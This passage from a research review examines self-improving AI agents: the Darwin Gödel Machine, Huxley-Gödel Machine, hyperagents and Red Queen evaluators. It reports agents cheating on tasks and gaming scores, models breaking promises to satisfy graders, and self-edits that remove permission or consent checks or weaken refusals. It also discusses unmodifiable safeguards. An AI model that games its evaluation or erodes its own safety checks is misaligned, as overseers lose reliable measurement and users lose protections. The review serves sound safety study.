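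A more direct remedy is to keep the measurement out of the agents' reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) puts all of a self-editing agent's safeguards in code the agent cannot modify, and scans its evaluation runs for reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest of the system and can halt it. This limits recursive self-improvement, since the system cannot improve what it cannot edit. The Gödel machine relies on proofs instead of a protected part, but the DGM has no proofs.

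### Cheating in current models

The DGM's experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

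These agents were not modifying themselves, so the rates do not apply directly. A search also has many chances to produce cheating. If each of 150 modifications had an independent 0.8% chance of gaming the score, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 70%, and selection would then tend to favour the cheating modification. A low cheating rate in the model is therefore not enough to make the winner of a long search trustworthy.

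Training can also make a model more inclined to please whatever grades it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run, which rewarded successful outputs and included no safety training. They taught one copy of each version that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and another copy that its grader rewarded honesty. They then gave the copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when taught that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The DGM can select for gamed scores even if its model has no such tendency, but a model with the tendency would probably produce more gamed edits to select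 from.

### Whether safety survives repeated modification

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations, but they did not measure this. A different group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), ran the most informative test so far in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They built part of their experiment from the DGM's code for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring.

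The researchers had AI models edit programs to make them cheaper to run. The programs had to check that a user had permission before each protected action. One way to save money is to store the result and check again only when the user's access token changes. This approach passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw the user's permission without changing the token, and a program that relied on the stored result kept acting without permission.

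In 22 of 48 runs, a search that kept its old scores still selected an unsafe program after 100 edits, although the archive always contained a correct one. When the researchers rescored the stored programs under the new rules, the search selected a safe program in all 48 runs, though separately composed tests still found six unsafe choices. Old scores are less of a problem for the DGM because its benchmark is fixed, but they would matter if the tasks evolved along with the agents.

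Zhang, Wang and colleagues also started with correct programs and followed them through 12 generations of editing. The largest loss came in tasks that required a user's consent. Only 33.3% of the 72 final programs were safe when each generation edited the program it had inherited, as happens in the DGM, compared with 90.3% when each generation edited the original program. Failures were rare in two of the other three kinds of task. With either thorough tests from the start or a rule that restored an earlier version that still passed, every final program was correct and the average running cost still fell by more than 43%.

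Safety declines less in agents that edit themselves while doing varied office and personal tasks. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let agents with fixed model weights rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, and compared them with copies that could not. The self-editing agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the copies. The researchers searched for tasks on which only the self-editing agent would fail, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use.

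Modifying the model itself may carry a larger risk. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models that continued to train themselves refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first but only about 70–75% after 500 steps. This can't happen in the DGM for now because its model's weights are frozen.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments kept the editing models fixed, much as the DGM kept its meta agent fixed, so none of this work measures how safety changes when the editor itself improves. A better editor might repair unsafe code sooner, or it might find more ways to pass a test without meeting the test's purpose.

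## Later tests of whether such agents get better at improving themselves

The DGM's designers assumed that an agent with a higher coding score would also be better at modifying agents. Later projects tested this more directly by comparing agents' scores with the quality of their descendants and by measuring how much improvement an agent could produce in a fixed number of attempts.

### Do high scorers have better descendants?

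An agent's metaproductivity is its capacity to produce good descendants, as distinct from its own benchmark score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, introduced the term and built a variant of the DGM around it, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). Schmidhuber is one of the authors. They work with an agent's clade, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants, and define:

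metaproductivity of a = E[ highest score in a's clade at the end of the search ]

Nobody knows this value in the middle of a search, so the program estimates it from the results so far:

estimate for a = passes in a's clade / attempts in a's clade

Suppose an agent passed 8 of 20 tasks and its two children passed 12 of 20 each. Its own score is 0.40, but pooling its results with its children's gives an estimate of 32/60, or 0.53. Another agent passed 10 of 20 and its two children only 6 of 20 each, so its estimate is 0.37. The DGM would choose the second agent as a parent almost twice as often as the first, because its formula doesn't include the children's scores. HGM would usually choose the first. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution that narrows around the estimate as results accumulate, then picks the agent with the highest number, so agents with few results are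 still chosen sometimes.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a program with access to true metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that trials are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. HGM can only roughly estimate metaproductivity, so the theorem supports choosing this measure but doesn't guarantee how HGM will behave.

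To test the measure, they compared each system's criterion for choosing parents with the score of an agent's best descendant. They included the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison built in 2025. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA uses its best agent as the meta agent and has a sub-agent study the archive and propose each change, a job that the DGM gave to o1. The weighted correlations below give more weight to predictions based on more task attempts.

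| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The DGM's guide has weighted correlations of 0.285 and 0.383 with the best descendant's score, so it accounts for only 8% to 15% of the variation in that score. HGM's guide correlates more strongly, though on SWE-bench its unweighted correlation is only slightly higher than SICA's.

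The correlation is weak partly because of how the test works. An agent's descendants include all the descendants of its children, so its best descendant is at least as good as the best descendant of any child. Scores tend to rise along a successful line, so its early members have low scores but excellent descendants. This lowers the correlation even if good coders make better edits. Inheritance raises the correlation, because a child keeps most of its parent's code and a strong parent therefore tends to have strong descendants even if no edit helps.

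Metaproductivity measures the level that descendants reach, while the second condition, that improvement makes a system better at improving, concerns how much they gain. The correlations are therefore decent evidence that a benchmark score is a poor way to choose parents, but they don't show whether better agents make better edits. Rong He's analysis of the DGM's logs addressed that question more directly and found no sign that they do.

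Wang, Piękos and colleagues also started the three systems from the same base agent and gave each 800 task attempts. GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5 mini attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while two Qwen3-Coder models did the same jobs for Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
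| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the DGM. Its saving in computer time is much larger, but some of that probably comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from better edits. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts on SWE-bench because its prompts had become too long for the model's context window.

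The DGM gained 13.3 points here, compared with 30 in its original experiment, which had a larger budget. In a longer HGM run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% after 8,000 attempts. The improvement carried over to SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, where the final agent scored 40.1% and its starting agent 34.8%. The final agent again roughly matched what engineers had already built, as SWE-agent, a leading human-built scaffold, scored 39.6% with the same model.

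### Making the improver editable

HGM changed how the search picks parents. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents can also change how they decide what to modify. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, two of the DGM's creators, wrote the paper with researchers from Meta and elsewhere. They published it in March 2026 and revised it in November.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. It has no separate o1 step. The first meta agent gets little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the archive, past results and the number of iterations left. The foundation model, the tasks, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

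On Polyglot, this brought no visible advantage. Over five runs, the median score on the 50 search tasks rose from 0.140 to 0.340, compared with 0.380 for the original DGM. On the full benchmark it reached 0.267, compared with 0.307 for the DGM. The new system reached these scores without a diagnosis prompt written for coding, though.

The researchers then tried two other kinds of task. In paper review, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search used walking as its task, and the final test was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. These are median test scores from five runs:

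| System | Paper review | Robotics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hand-customised DGM | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The lead over the hand-customised DGM is not statistically significant on either task. The gap between editable and fixed meta agents is significant on both, and looks far larger than in the DGM's own ablation. But the starting agent's score of zero on paper review is misleading, because its answers were not in the required format, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is an interface failure. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent can score about 0.5 by giving the same answer every time in the right format. Most of the rise to 0.710 could therefore come from fixing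 the output format.

### Measuring the ability to improve

The most useful part of the work is a measure called imp@50. The researchers freeze a meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents from a given starting agent. They pick the one that does best on validation tasks, and imp@50 is its test score minus the starting agent's. Because the meta agent cannot change during the test, the result reflects how good an improver it already was.

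They applied this to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task new to all the agents. From each earlier run on paper review and robotics, they selected the agent whose descendants had gained most on average, giving less weight to gains that took more generations. This criterion rewards gains over the parent, which HGM's estimate does not.

| Meta agent | Median imp@50 |
| --- | --- |
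| Initial hyperagent | 0.0 |
| From hand-customised DGM runs | 0.0 |
| From hyperagent runs | 0.630 |

The five hyperagents gained between 0.54 and 0.63, while the initial one never gained more than 0.13 in five runs. If the earlier experience made no difference, all five hyperagent runs would beat all five initial runs by chance only once in 252 times. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues transferred the two parts separately, the meta agent gave 0.620 and the task agent 0.100, so almost all the benefit came from the procedure for making improvements.

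Meta agents had sensibly added code to that procedure to record scores across generations and store notes for later versions. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, and a later change had overcorrected, making the agent accept 94% of papers. The next edit set explicit thresholds for rejection.

This is the best evidence so far for the second condition, but it covers a narrow case. The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format. A hand-written grader scored 0.670 on the same test, so the hyperagents improved a broken program to roughly the level of a good prompt. An agent that checks its past results will notice a score of zero and look for the cause, which may account for much of the 0.630. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also counted iterations, not compute, and an evolved agent may use more model calls in each iteration.

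The DGM agents that scored zero in mathematics grading came from runs on paper review and robotics, not coding, and a fixed, hand-written step still chose what they should modify. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that the DGM's coding agents got better at improving coding agents. To test whether they did, one could freeze the DGM's base agent and its best agent, and let each spend 50 iterations improving the same coding program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

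The researchers also tested whether improvements compound. Starting from the transferred hyperagents, they ran 200 more iterations on mathematics grading and allowed the meta agent to keep changing. The median score reached 0.640, against 0.610 for runs that started from the initial agent, and the difference was not significant. The transferred agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations with the meta agent frozen, so allowing the meta agent to change for 200 iterations produced a score only about one percentage point higher on a test of 100 tasks. The head start from transfer was useful because it sped up early progress, but it mostly disappeared later, and the third condition requires gains that build on each other. The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

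### Whether the search is open-ended

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe open-endedness as the ability to keep inventing new and increasingly complex things without a fixed objective or end. Neither the DGM nor its hyperagent version is open-ended in this sense, because the benchmark and the search rule are fixed. The hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, and the researchers suggest this may be because the tasks and evaluation were fixed.

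In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The agents started from random choice and soon reinvented standard methods that balance strong candidates against little-tried ones. Their rules gave an average score of 0.491 over paper review and robotics, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was significant.

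Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, went after the fixed evaluation. Their system combines hyperagents with HGM's way of choosing parents, and also evolves AI evaluators, such as a code reviewer. It works in stages:

1. One evaluator stays frozen for a whole stage and grades every agent, in addition to any ordinary tests.
2. Meanwhile the search evolves rival evaluators and scores them on examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected.
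3. At the end of the stage, a rival takes over only if it does better on those examples.
4. The program then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from the same kind of search with fixed evaluation. The new search kept finding better agents after the fixed one had stopped. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which scored 68.8% with a simple standard scaffold. All the reported scores for evolved agents on this benchmark are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test set may have as few as 28 tasks. If so, the two agents differed by two tasks. The benefit shrank at high reasoning effort, where the simple scaffold scored 83.0%, the agent from the fixed search 82.1% and the agent from the new search 85.7%.

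Evolving evaluators may matter more where no benchmark exists. In paper writing, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the new system's writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed search, at similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, but the other three also preferred the new writer. In proof writing, without the researchers' own grader, the best new agent scored 4.03 out of 7, about the same as a human-designed system (4.08).

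In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, an article about the project, Iacob argues that a self-improving agent can only become as good as the test that scores it. This is a little too strong, since the DGM's best SWE-bench agent also improved on Polyglot, which was not used to score agents during its search. But selection cannot favour differences that the test does not detect, so progress is likely to level off when the test can no longer distinguish better agents. The Red Queen system reduces this limit but does not remove it, because the examples used to judge its evaluators are fixed. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues accept that these examples may limit how good an evaluator can become. They try to overcome this by also rewarding new evaluators for rejecting AI-written work that the old ones had accepted. The Cambridge article describes the work as preliminary and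 says that much longer searches are needed to see how far the system can improve.

### Evidence from the leading laboratories

AI developers now make claims about a different loop, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next foundation model. In a Financial Times interview in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. This is the company's account of its own success, and it is hard to judge without knowing how fast the same staff would have progressed with weaker AI.

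Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed that record for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

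If AI were speeding up AI research, one would expect an acceleration, but other causes could also produce one. A forum user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining, solved the problem, and then had spare computing power. The explanation fits the timing, and the loss curve alone cannot rule it out. Loss is also only a partial measure of ability, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* while releasing Anthropic's own curve.

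The DGM provides little evidence for or against these claims, because it never changes its model's weights and so cannot affect pretraining loss. The plateaus in the scaffold experiments may only reflect a limit on how much better prompts and tools can improve a fixed model's performance, which a laboratory can escape by training a new model. Equally, an agent that can repair its own editing tool may be no help with training research, where a single large run can take months.

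The DGM's method is more relevant to AI laboratories than its results are. A laboratory could give some researchers last year's AI assistants and others the current ones, with the same computing budget, and compare their progress. This experiment would correspond to the DGM's comparison with a fixed meta agent, and a curve of loss over time cannot replace it.
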